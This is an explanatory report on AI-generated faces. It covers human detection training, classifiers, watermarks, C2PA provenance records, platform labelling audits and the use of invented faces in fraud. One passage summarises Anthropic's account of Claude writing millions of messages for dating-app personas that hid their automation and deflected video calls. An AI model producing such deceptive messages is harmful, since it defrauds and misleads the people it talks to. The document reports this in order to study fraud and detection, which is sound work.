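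This is the largest improvement in any of these experiments, and greater suspicion cannot explain it, because every set of three contained exactly one AI face. Practice does not explain it either, because a control group that took the test twice without training did not improve as much. A Canadian team repeated the training with new participants. One of its leaders, Jim Tanaka, says in MacLaurin's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* that accuracy increased by nearly 30% in less than an hour.

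However, having two real faces for comparison makes the task easier than judging a lone profile picture. The test faces were new to the participants, but StyleGAN3 had generated both the training and test faces, so people may have learned what is typical of StyleGAN3 rather than of AI-generated faces in general.

### New generators and fading memories

In the Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), Dawel gives two reasons to doubt the value of teaching people to look for flaws in AI-generated faces. Generators keep improving, and fraudsters may avoid pictures with obvious faults. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* adds that a clue can disappear after a software update or a change of prompt.

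Guo and colleagues catalogued such clues in 500 images from five generators: StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3, another GAN called GRAM-HD, the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 3.5, and the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-5. More than half of the StyleGAN2 faces with earrings had a mismatched pair. The GPT-5 images had no faulty earrings, teeth, ears or glasses, so someone who had learned to check teeth and earrings would find nothing wrong. More than half of the GPT-5 images looked too perfect, and some had overly smooth hair or very plain backgrounds.

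Advice about general impressions can become outdated in the same way. DISCERN-AI's advice to ignore smooth skin is sensible for StyleGAN2 faces. But Guo and colleagues found overly smooth skin in more than half of their Stable Diffusion images, and it was also a useful cue for spotting the Firefly faces in Ivory and colleagues' experiment.

Guo and colleagues tested 524 people before and after training to see how closely a lesson needs to match the generator that made the faces. Each person saw AI faces from only one of five generators. A general lesson, with a five-minute video and ten practice questions, covered all five. A specific lesson was shorter and covered only the generator in that person's test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when participants judged one face at a time.

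| Generator | General lesson, before → after | Specific lesson, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5 → 67.6 | 58.0 → 68.4 |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3 → 72.0 | 65.1 → 79.2 |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8 → 77.3 | 70.0 → 83.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0 → 81.2 | 89.4 → 97.4 |
| GPT-5 | 75.1 → 75.7 | 82.0 → 93.9 |

The specific lesson worked significantly better than the general one for Stable Diffusion and GPT-5. The general lesson made people worse at judging the Stable Diffusion set, because they began to call more of the real photographs fake. The study had no untrained group, so practice or an easier second test could explain some of the gains. Neither can explain the difference between the lessons, since both groups took the same tests. Practice may also have contributed little, since accuracy in Rehman and colleagues' control group barely changed between the two halves.

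The advantage of training people to spot faces from a specific generator is hard to use outside a laboratory, because someone looking at a stranger's profile picture does not know which generator might have made it.

Faces from newer generators were not always harder to detect. Before training, people were much better at detecting faces from Stable Diffusion and GPT-5 than those from the older StyleGAN2. They also found StyleGAN3 faces easier to detect than StyleGAN2 faces, although Gray and colleagues attribute their participants' low scores to StyleGAN3 being more advanced. The choice of pictures may matter as much as the generator's age. Guo and colleagues compiled their catalogue from unretouched output, whereas a fraudster can keep only the best images.

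None of these face experiments trained people on one generator and tested them on another. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) comes closest, though it showed its 1,200 US participants pictures of many kinds. Its lessons used mostly DALL·E 3 images, while its test included Midjourney images and fakes that had spread widely online. The lessons improved recognition of AI images by up to 13 points without making people more sceptical of real ones. This result may not apply to faces, because pictures of whole scenes contain hands, shadows and written signs, which a close portrait usually lacks.

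The evidence on whether the training lasts is more encouraging. Participants in the DISCERN-AI experiments still scored above chance 20 days later, even after a shortened lesson. Guo and colleagues retested 342 of their participants after five months and found no significant decline in any of 20 comparisons. However, they reused the faces from the test that followed the lesson, so people may have remembered some of them. Each comparison also involved only about 34 people on average, too few to rule out a modest decline. Results were similar for some new faces, but the researchers did not match these in difficulty to the earlier ones.

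Neither of two experiments suggests that training makes people overconfident about the kind of face they have studied. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, confidence rose from 3.41 to 3.78 on a five-point scale after the specific lesson, and accuracy rose too. Confidence hardly changed after the general lesson. Dawel and colleagues found that people's confidence matched their accuracy only after training. The risk of false confidence is greater with other kinds of face, because a person who checks for familiar flaws and finds none may feel surer than before that the face is real, but these experiments did not measure that.

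### Pooling answers and selecting viewers

Organisations that check many profiles could combine several people's judgments instead of relying on one, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Gray and colleagues note that pooling improved detection in a 2024 study by Kramer and Cartledge, but only among super-recognisers in a study by Dunn and colleagues.

A calculation shows how both could be right. Suppose nine people judge a face independently and the majority decides. If each person is right 57% of the time, as Dunn and colleagues' super-recognisers were, the majority will be right about 67% of the time. If each is right 43% of the time, like Miller and colleagues' participants, the majority will be right only about 33% of the time. At 50%, pooling changes nothing. In practice people tend to misjudge the same faces, so the effect would be smaller in both directions. Pooling therefore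 helps with generators whose faces people already detect slightly better than chance, and harms accuracy when they do worse than chance. Training should come first, since it can move people from below chance to above it. Gray and colleagues suggest combining training and pooling for super-recognisers but did not test it.

Another option is to select gifted viewers. Trained super-recognisers did best in Gray and colleagues' experiments, and the researchers propose that super-recognisers could interpret the output of detection software. But face recognition tests don't reliably identify the best detectors, since some of Dunn and colleagues' controls outscored super-recognisers. Dunn suggested to Gilbert that there may be "super-AI-face-detectors" whose strategies others could learn. *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent and predicted by object recognition ability* (Gauthier,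 2026) links detection skill to a general ability to recognise objects, as Chow and colleagues had done.

An employer could select people more directly with a detection test that uses faces from several current generators, but should not expect too much even then. Gray and colleagues' trained super-recognisers missed 36% of the AI faces and mistook about the same share of real faces for AI, which is far too many errors for an identity check. Selection also does not help a private person who receives a message from a stranger.

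### Checking identity by other means

People can also learn to verify a stranger without judging the face, and better image generators do not make such checks less reliable. Dawel told Gilbert that "recognising the limits of our own judgement will become increasingly important", which favours teaching people when to distrust their eyes.

Reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online, is a common recommendation. Geissler and colleagues point out that it takes time and effort and must be repeated for every suspect image. It also works better for stolen photographs, which may lead back to their owners, than for newly generated faces, which have no original to find. A search without results is weak evidence that a face is fake, because many real people's pictures are not online either.

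Zoom and Tinder let users submit biometric identification, such as a retinal scan, as evidence that a real person is behind a profile, according to Scientific American. Viewers then don't have to rely on judging the picture, but this helps only if the other person has taken part and the viewer treats a missing check as a reason for caution.

Research on false news gives reason to test such advice before relying on it. Kamali and colleagues describe an evaluation of Facebook's tips for spotting false news, which included checking sources. The tips improved Americans' ability to tell true from false stories by 26.5%, but the effect did not last, and people who rarely used social media did not improve. They also cite Aslett and colleagues (2024), who found that searching online to check a false story can make people more likely to believe it. Searching for an invented person could likewise make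 the person seem more real if it turned up other fake profiles with the same name and face.

All of these checks depend on someone first becoming suspicious. McGuire and colleagues make this point about hidden marks in images, which viewers are unlikely to look for unless they already doubt the picture. A lesson could therefore teach people to check whenever a specific event occurs, for example to verify any new contact who asks for money, whatever the face looks like. To test such a lesson, researchers would need to count how many people do the check when a request arrives weeks later, without a reminder.

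## Detection software, watermarks and signed records of origin

Software can check a picture without relying on a person's ability to judge faces. Programs called classifiers look for traces that image generators tend to leave. Other programs look for a watermark, which is a hidden signal that the company behind a generator adds to its pictures, or for a provenance record, which is signed data attached to the file that lists how the picture was made and edited. Anyone can run a classifier on any picture, but watermarks and provenance records help only if someone added them and they are still there.

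### Classifiers

A classifier uses an image's pixels to score how likely the image is to be AI-generated, usually from 0 to 1. Developers train it to match the labels on a set of real and generated images. The user sets a threshold, often 0.5, and treats every image that scores above it as AI-generated. The classifier may rely on patterns among neighbouring pixels that no viewer would notice. *SlopeGuard* (2026), for instance, uses the slope of an image's frequency spectrum, which measures how quickly detail fades from coarse to fine. It averaged 97.5% accuracy on images from 17 generators and exceeded 90% on 16 of them.

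Scores like this can mislead if the real and generated images in a test differ in some irrelevant way. In GenImage, a common benchmark, the real and generated images have been compressed by different amounts, so a program could score well by recognising compression. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) reduces the problem by compressing all the generated images to the same standard before testing.

Classifiers also tend to do worse on generators that were missing from their training data. *SSAFE* (2026) compared several training collections. After training on 288,000 images from only two generation methods, its detector scored 90.2% on the older generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, 68.9% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 56.4% on Flux 1.0 Dev. After training on 10,000 images from eight methods, it scored between 98% and 99% on all three. The variety of methods evidently mattered more than the number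 of images. But the smaller collection may have included generators closely related to those tested, so the higher scores don't predict how well the detector would do on a generator released next year.

Online platforms also shrink and compress pictures, which can erase fine traces. *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2025) reports that most detectors do very well on benchmarks, but their performance drops sharply on content shared online. The paper introduces a test set of 10,000 images from four social media platforms.

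Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, ran ten classifiers on that set and several others. They measured balanced accuracy, which is

(share of AI images caught + share of real images accepted) / 2

so that guessing gives 50%. Scores on the 2025 social media set ranged from 54% to 96%, which means that some classifiers did not collapse. The ten averaged 85% on Synthbuster, a standard set of diffusion images, but only 71% on RRDataset, which tests images after transmission through platforms or recapture from a screen. Nine of the ten did worse on RRDataset. The two sets contain different pictures, however, so compression may not explain the whole gap.

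Yu and colleagues' own test is harder. They used news reports, fact-checks and social media posts to find 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated publicly, and added 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Besides the ten classifiers, they tested 14 multimodal language models, which can answer questions about pictures, including six that specialised in detecting fakes.

| Type of detector | Number tested | AI images caught | Real photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
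|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | 10 | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| Specialised language models | 6 | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| General-purpose language models | 8 | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |

All ten classifiers did worse here than their average on the older benchmarks. One fell from 95% to 61%. Changing the threshold would not have fixed this, because the scores had become worse at ranking AI images above real ones.

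The general-purpose models did best, partly because they could use information other than the pixels. Some flagged an image because the pictured event had never happened, others because of a visible watermark or a suspicious caption. When the researchers cropped away the surroundings of 126 images, these models' detection rate fell by 12.8 percentage points, while the classifiers' rose by 5. The results cannot be applied directly to faces. A portrait of an invented stranger offers little of this context, but the test also included small edits to genuine photographs, which are probably harder to detect than a wholly generated portrait.

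Using several detectors doesn't reliably help. Of the 600 AI images, 222 passed as real on at least three quarters of the 24 detectors. Yu and colleagues paired detectors of different types and flagged an image if either member of the pair did. This raised balanced accuracy, compared with one member alone, in 103 of 188 pairs. In the other 85, the extra false alarms cancelled out or outweighed the extra catches.

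### Rare faces and false alarms

If AI-generated faces are rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms, as human viewers do. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, 500 of them with AI-generated faces, and its detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 475 accounts correctly and 9,995 wrongly.

| | Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
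| AI-generated face | 500 | 475 | 25 |
| Any other picture | 999,500 | 9,995 | 989,505 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,470 | 989,530 |

Only 475 of the 10,470 flagged accounts, or about 4.5%, have an AI-generated face. In general,

share of flags that are correct = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the proportion of accounts with AI-generated faces, h is the proportion of those that the detector catches and f is the proportion of other accounts that it wrongly flags. Catching all 500 faces would raise the result only to 4.8%. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one ordinary account in 2,100.

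These invented rates are better than any detector achieved on Yu and colleagues' images. The best detector, Gemini-3.8-Flash, caught 60% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.57% of the photographs. At Gemini's rates, fewer than 2% of the flags in the example would be correct.

The same detector is much more useful on accounts that are already under suspicion. Suppose moderators run it on 1,000 accounts that users have reported for fraud, 200 of which have AI-generated faces. It would flag 190 of the 200 and 8 of the other 800, so 96% of the flags would be correct. A platform can therefore use the detector to help investigate suspicious accounts, but if it suspended every account flagged in a general scan, it would wrongly suspend thousands of people.

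### People working with a detector

A moderator or fraud investigator may see a detector's verdict before making the final decision. *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of this arrangement with 1,560 people. Participants in the main experiment judged 18 faces alone, then 18 more with help from a classifier. Two thirds of the faces came from six GANs and the rest were photographs.

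Without help, participants got about 56% right. Showing them a heat map of the areas that most influenced the classifier made no significant difference, with or without the classifier's prediction. Showing only the prediction raised accuracy to 59%, or to 61% with a better classifier.

The two classifiers were only about 50% and 60% accurate, so the researchers made up verdicts for an imaginary detector that was right 90% of the time. Participants who saw these verdicts scored only 63%, and those who also learned the detector's accuracy scored 65%. Anyone who copied every verdict would have scored about 90%.

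The detector's advice had little influence on participants. Someone who was right 56% of the time and ignored the detector would still agree with it on about 55% of the faces by chance, and participants who did not know its accuracy agreed with it on 63%. They also received no feedback on their answers, so they had little basis for trusting it. Relying on it so little protected them from bad advice, and they still scored 57% with a detector that was right only 10% of the time.

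In the main experiment, participants accepted verdicts of "authentic" more readily than verdicts of "synthetic". This lowered their scores in a test where most faces were AI-generated. On a platform where such faces are rare, doubting a verdict of "synthetic" would usually be right.

People and software may still complement each other if they make different mistakes. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested 136 people and four general-purpose AI models on the kind of pictures people submit in legal disputes, such as damaged cars and spoiled food. The people were right 64.8% of the time. The models flagged none of the 200 real photographs, but on average caught only 5.9% of the images from the hardest generator. Human and model errors were largely unrelated, but the four models tended to make the same mistakes.

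These models look much more reliable when they flag an image than when they don't. But 200 photographs are too few to show that false alarms are rare enough for a general scan. A model that wrongly flagged 1% of photographs would have about a 13% chance of making no such error among 200, yet it would flag 9,995 ordinary accounts in the example above.

### Watermarks

A watermark avoids some of these problems because the software looks for a signal that someone added on purpose. According to *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google DeepMind's SynthID uses a program called an encoder to add the signal after an image has been generated, so the same system can serve many generators. A matching decoder later judges whether an image carries the signal. The designers had to decide when the decoder should give no verdict because the evidence is too weak.

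Google DeepMind designed its invisible SynthID watermark to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots (Rijo, *Explaining SynthID*, 2026). That makes it more durable than metadata stored alongside the image. Some companies also use visible marks, such as the small ghost Snapchat puts on its AI images (*AI Watermarking*, 2026). No mark is certain to survive, and people can deliberately remove some of them.

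Until recently, few people could check for SynthID watermarks without going through Google's Gemini or OpenAI's website. On 7 October 2026, Google opened a checking site to everyone, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. According to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026), the site recognises watermarks from services run by Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. Google says more than 180 billion items already carry the watermark (gen-ai.news, 2026, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*).

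A positive result is strong evidence that someone used one of these companies' AI tools. A negative result does not rule out AI, because the image may come from another generator or have lost its watermark. Rijo (2026) makes this point in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* and adds that the site bars bulk queries. It is therefore useful for checking a suspicious profile picture, but not for research that requires scanning large numbers of images.

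Even a correctly detected SynthID mark does not show that the person in the picture is invented, because SynthID also marks real photographs edited with AI. Suppose that 300 of the 500 AI-generated faces in the earlier example carry a readable mark, and that 1% of the other account holders have retouched their own portraits with a tool that adds one. A perfect decoder would flag pictures of 300 invented people and 9,995 real ones. To separate them, the platform would need to know what the AI tool had done to each picture.

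Other companies' checking tools are less dependable. New laws in California and the EU require many providers to offer one. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication about digital deception, and the human rights group WITNESS looked for tools from thirteen companies. Indicator reported that they found tools from six and fooled all but one of the tools.

### Signed provenance records

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Its records, called Content Credentials, each contain a manifest, which is a set of signed statements about the file's origin, its edits and any use of AI.

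In simplified form, the camera, generator or editing program performs three operations:

h = H(image)

manifest = statements + h

signature = Sign(private key, manifest)

H is a hash function, which turns the image into a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the image. The private key is a secret number that only the signer should hold. To check a record, a program called a validator computes the code again and compares it with h. It then checks the signature with the matching public key and uses a certificate to identify the key's owner. The validator takes a file with its record and returns a list of statements and a result showing whether the signature is valid.

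Many pictures instead carry plain text fields defined by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), one of which can identify a picture as AI-generated. Google and Meta read such fields to label AI images, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining IPTC metadata*, but the fields are unsigned, so they offer no protection against false entries.

Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to attach a signed record of origin to its pictures, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Some Nikon cameras and Google phones can now do the same, and Adobe has added the records to its editing software. Many image generators attach them too. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) examined files from ten popular AI tools and found verifiable C2PA records from six. Of the other four, one added only unsigned metadata,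 two added unsigned metadata and a visible watermark, and one added only a visible watermark. The EU has required machine-readable marks of some kind since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### From the generator to the viewer

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a portrait of a woman who does not exist. The file comes with a signed statement that AI made it and a SynthID watermark in the pixels. The user opens it in an editing program that supports C2PA and changes the background. The program adds this change to the record and signs the new version. At this point, anyone who receives the file can check its whole history.

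The user then posts the portrait on a social network. The platform's software may read the record and add a label, but it usually also makes a smaller copy of the picture without the record. When Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded a ChatGPT image in September 2026, Instagram and X labelled it as AI-generated and TikTok did not. The researchers then downloaded their test posts where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original marks were gone, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still detect their own companies' marks.

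Whether a viewer sees an AI label depends on the platform's design. TikTok and X show all their AI labels directly. Only 60% of the labels the researchers found on Instagram were immediately visible, as were 82% of those on YouTube, and viewers had to open the post's description to find the rest. If another person saves the portrait and uses it for a new account, the signed record will probably be missing. The watermark may remain, but a visitor to the profile will not know about it without running a check.

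A genuine photograph can lose its record of origin in the same way. A camera may sign the picture, and an editing program may add a note that the owner cropped it. After the upload, the viewer may see a portrait with no record, as with the AI-generated one.

### Audits of the platforms

To test how often platforms label AI content that they should be able to recognise, Indicator posted 516 AI images and videos on five platforms in its first audit, published in October 2025. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Indicator quotes Andy Parsons of Adobe as saying that many platforms read C2PA records but sometimes use them only internally. In a Washington Post test listed in the AI Incident Database, none of the platforms tested kept the Content Credentials on an AI video. Only YouTube indicated that the video was not real, in the description.

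Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran theirs in September with 17 files from ten tools. The table shows the share of uploads each platform labelled.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% |
| YouTube | about half | 63% |
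| LinkedIn | 67% | – |
| Pinterest | 67% | – |
| X | – | 41% |

The platforms probably improved between the two audits, but the table cannot show by how much, because the files came from different tools. The September results also come from very few uploads; YouTube, for example, received only eight.

Some of the failures in March occurred because generators and platforms were using different kinds of data, according to IPTC. Meta's generator wrote the unsigned IPTC field, while Google and OpenAI put the same information inside C2PA records. Instagram apparently read the field but not the records, and LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both, but could not process the version of the C2PA record that Google used. IPTC recommends that generators write both kinds of data.

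Files that come straight from a generator should be the easiest to label, because people who want to deceive may use generators that add no marks, or remove the marks before posting. Rijsbosch and colleagues also searched the platforms for posts on sensitive subjects such as war, floods and politicians, and examined 400 of them by hand. They judged 43 to be realistic fabrications, nearly all made with AI, and found a platform label on only 14. The true labelling rate may be lower, because the researchers counted only posts with clear signs of fabrication and may have missed the most convincing ones.

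None of these audits tested profile pictures. The researchers uploaded posts, so their results don't show whether platforms check profile pictures too. *Instagram AI disclosure policy* (Rodrigue, 2026) describes a separate Instagram label, "AI-generated profile", for accounts that feature an AI-generated person. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, users apply Instagram's account-level label themselves, so a fraudster can leave it off.

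Platforms are relying more on automatic detection. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026 (The News International, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, 2026), and both Meta and TikTok introduced AI detectors around that summer (EBU Spotlight, 2026). X is testing automatic labels that explain why its software flagged a post (Hutchinson, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, 2026). On 2 December Instagram announced that it would stop recommending realistic AI content from users who fail to label it. The company admits that its systems will make mistakes and lets users request a review (Hutchinson, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, 2026). If these systems include classifiers, the base-rate problem applies to them too, and some users who request a review will have posted genuine photographs.

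### What a valid signature can show

A valid signature supports statements about a file, not about the person who posted it. A fraudster can steal a signed photograph of a real woman and use it under a false name, even if the photograph's record is accurate in every detail. Conversely, someone may openly use an AI-generated portrait, with a record that identifies it as such, just to stay anonymous. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a file's history from the truth of what it appears to show, and points out that C2PA covers only the history.

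They also found weaknesses in how the standard protects that history. Adam Horshack had shown that a Nikon Z6 III could sign an AI-generated image. Nikon cancelled the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one widely used validator still reported the signature as valid. Another reported it as invalid, and neither showed that Nikon had cancelled the certificate. The signature may also leave parts of a file unprotected. The researchers changed the location in a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a validator displayed the false location without a warning.

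Genuine records can also fail the check. A picture from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. They conclude that people should not yet rely on C2PA for important purposes such as legal evidence. Google's phone and a January 2026 version of the standard include some of their suggestions, but the April version addressed none of their remaining concerns.

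A missing record is weak evidence that a face is AI-generated, because most pictures have no record by the time a viewer sees them. Suppose that in the example with 1,000,000 accounts, 2% of the ordinary pictures still have a valid camera record and none of the 500 AI-generated faces do. AI-generated faces would then make up 0.051% of the pictures without a record, compared with 0.050% of all the pictures. Treating a missing record as suspicious would cast doubt on almost every account.

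A missing record would be a stronger reason for suspicion if most honest users had one, but signing every picture could expose people who need anonymity. Masnick (2026) describes a scenario from a WITNESS report in which a filmmaker gives her name, email address and country when she installs C2PA-enabled software. She later wants to send journalists footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously, but the record could identify her, even though she never used AI.

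## Invented faces in fraud

A fraudster who uses an AI-generated face still has to start a conversation, win the target's confidence and collect the money. The face helps far more with some of these tasks than with others. Many fraudsters still use stolen photographs of real people instead. *What to know about the innocent people romance scammers use as bait* (Gelineau, 2026) describes the people whose pictures end up on false profiles.

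### What the face contributes at each stage

A scam built on an invented person usually begins with a profile. A generated profile picture costs almost nothing, and the fraudster can match it to the target by asking for a face of a certain age, ethnicity and profession. Unlike a stolen photograph, it has no original that a reverse image search could find. A fraudster with hundreds of accounts can also give each one a different face, so investigators cannot connect the accounts by looking for a repeated picture.

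At first contact, the small advantage of AI-generated faces in trust ratings may help persuade the target to reply.

The conversation that follows depends much more on words. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes the usual course of a cryptocurrency investment scam. The scammers make contact by text message, social media, advertisement or dating app, and soon move the conversation to a messaging service. They introduce the target to supposed experts and a fake trading platform that displays invented profits. Over the weeks this takes, the face mainly has to stay consistent, so the scammers need a tool that can place it in new scenes.

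A fraudster who uses a still picture of an invented person has a problem if the target or a company asks for a live video call, because nobody has that face. The fraudster must avoid the call, put a real person on it, or use software that lays the invented face over a real person's face as it moves.

The face probably matters little by the time a target pays. Targets of an investment scam send money because they believe the profits shown on the screen are real, and when they try to withdraw their money, the scammers demand taxes and fees as well. In a 2026 warning, the FBI describes scammers who pose as FBI staff to deceive earlier victims again, partly with AI-generated videos.

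### Romance and investment fraud

Romance scammers seem to have started using invented people quite recently. The research company Graphika found little generative AI in the romance scams it examined for a 2025 report. Graphika investigator le Roux (2026) reports in *Fauxmantic Overtures* that scammers have since been moving from stolen pictures and celebrity impersonations to detailed false personas. He describes a network that used AI-generated or AI-enhanced pictures and videos of supposed dating candidates to attract people to 26 websites. The sites catered to older people, wealthy singles or particular ethnic groups, which shows how fraudsters can match a face to an audience. Visitors risked losing fees and sensitive personal data. Many of the pictures looked convincing at a glance but had visible flaws, so the operators evidently did not need perfect faces.

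Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, describes a larger operation in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A China-based studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and write messages for their users, although it advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person.

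The studio instructed the personas to hide that they were automated, deflect requests for video calls, and move each conversation through fixed stages. Other software faked likes and profile visits and tracked users who were becoming suspicious. About one profile in four belonged to a real person, whom the studio paid for messages, video calls and social media follows to make the app seem authentic. Users had a limited allowance of messages and bought more with in-app coins. The studio made its money from many of these purchases, so no persona had to ask for a large transfer.

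An image-editing model made the personas' pictures. Anthropic does not specify whether they showed invented people or were altered photographs of real ones, so the case is better evidence about invented identities than about invented faces.

Invented faces and financial losses do not always occur together. In August 2026 prosecutors charged two men over a scheme that began in February 2022, before most current image generators existed. According to *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged With Defrauding Over Two Dozen* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon, 2026), one man met women through dating apps under a false persona, while the other pretended to be his financial adviser. The women allegedly lost more than $1.3 million. *Man seeking love travels 2,000 km to meet an AI-generated woman* (Bradbury, 2026) describes a man who acted on an influencer's invitation to join her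 on a farm. The influencer did not exist, but the invitation was made in public videos, and the man's journey alone is not evidence of fraud.

Unlike invented faces, likeness deepfakes rely on trust that a real person has already earned. Agence France-Presse's *Fake Dubai prince scam* (2026) describes fraudsters who used live face-swapping to appear on video calls as a well-known Dubai prince. One woman paid 100,000 pesos ($1,625) for what her supposed suitor said was a marriage certificate, according to Geo News' *AI romance scam impersonating Dubai prince ensnares victims* (2026). In the 2024 fraud against the engineering company Arup, an employee in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with imitations of senior colleagues. The fraudsters needed the faces of people with authority over company payments because an invented stranger could not have given that employee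 orders.

### Fake job applicants

Employers face a related problem with North Korean IT workers, who use false identities to get remote jobs and send their earnings to their government. In October 2026 the US charged 14 people over a scheme that had placed workers in more than 70 American companies and earned about $3 million, according to IANS's *US busts North Korean IT network, 14 charged* (2026). These figures don't show how many applicants used AI-generated faces.

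Fraudulent applicants have several ways to avoid showing employers their real faces. Skadden's *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, lists stolen identities, synthetic identities and reluctance to join live video calls among the warning signs. It adds that the FBI has warned of face-swapping during interviews. A swapped face may be invented, or it may be a likeness deepfake that copies the person whose identity the applicant has stolen. Some applicants use neither kind of face. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, describes accomplices who appear on camera while the real worker blames technical trouble and answers the questions by phone or chat.

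The face may matter less than the practical arrangements needed once the worker is hired. The worker must receive a company laptop, appear to connect from the right country and get paid. Skadden's list therefore includes both US residents who keep the laptops in their homes and software that lets someone abroad control those laptops.

### Sellers, reviewers and synthetic identities

A profile picture matters less for a fake marketplace seller than for a fake romantic partner, because buyers also look at the goods, the price and the ratings. It matters even less for a fake reviewer, because many readers never open the reviewer's profile. An invented face can make either account look more complete, and the FBI (2024) has warned that criminals use AI to create fictitious profiles in large numbers. But the FBI's loss figures for undelivered goods don't show what picture a seller used, and the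 FBI has no separate category for fake reviews.

Opening a bank account is harder because banks usually require an identity document. A synthetic identity combines real and invented details, such as a genuine identification number and a false name. An invented face suits it because the fraudster can use the same face on the document and in the picture submitted with it. A bank that compares only these two images will find that they match. The fraud should fail if the bank compares them with the photograph held by the authority that issued the document.

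Forged documents are easy to obtain. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) announced that the creator of the website OnlyFake had pleaded guilty to selling more than 10,000 digital fake IDs. But a forged ID can carry anybody's portrait, so these may not all have shown invented faces. Anthropic (2025) describes AI-powered services that supply synthetic identities to other criminals, so a fraudster does not need to know how to make one.

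### What the loss figures count

Americans reported to the Internet Crime Complaint Center losses of $20.9 billion in 2025. The FBI marks a complaint as "AI related" if it contains any reference to artificial intelligence. The table shows losses for the crimes most relevant here.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
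| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Non-payment or non-delivery | $503 million | $3.7 million | 0.7% |
| Employment | $363 million | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Identity theft | $186 million | $1.6 million | 0.9% |
| All types | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

None of these figures isolates AI-generated images, let alone invented faces. They include complaints in which the victim suspected a chatbot or a cloned voice, or the scammer was selling a bogus AI trading program. The romance category includes calls that imitate a relative in distress, which cost victims more than $5 million in AI-related cases. The employment category mainly covers people who lose money through a job they believe is genuine, so it reveals little about companies that hire impostors. The FBI notes that AI-assisted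 job interviews seem to cause little direct loss, because the usual aim is access to the company's network.

The true total could be higher, since many victims never report a fraud or never learn that AI played a part. The FBI cites total investment losses of over $8 billion as evidence that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. This figure does not show that, because the losses that victims did not link to AI may not have involved it.

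Average losses don't show that AI makes these scams more damaging. Losses averaged about $30,000 in AI-related romance complaints, compared with $40,000 in all romance complaints. For investment fraud, the average was about $145,000 in AI-related complaints and $119,000 in all complaints. Victims who mention AI may differ from the others in many ways, so neither comparison measures the effect of AI.

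Losses to romance scams rose by 38% in 2025, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*. But the FBI's comparisons for people over 60 include no AI-related figures before that year, so they cannot show whether AI contributed to the rise.

### Why cheap scale may matter more than trust

A fraudster who contacts 1,000,000 people and hears back from 0.5% of them gets 5,000 replies. Nightingale and Farid reported that people rated AI-generated faces 7.7% more trustworthy than real ones. If using an AI-generated face raised the reply rate by the same proportion, from 0.5% to about 0.54%, the fraudster would gain 385 replies, while doubling the number of contacts would add 5,000.

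| | Contacts | Reply rate | Replies | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 5,000 | – |
| More trusted face | 1,000,000 | 0.5385% | 5,385 | 385 |
| Twice the contacts | 2,000,000 | 0.5% | 10,000 | 5,000 |

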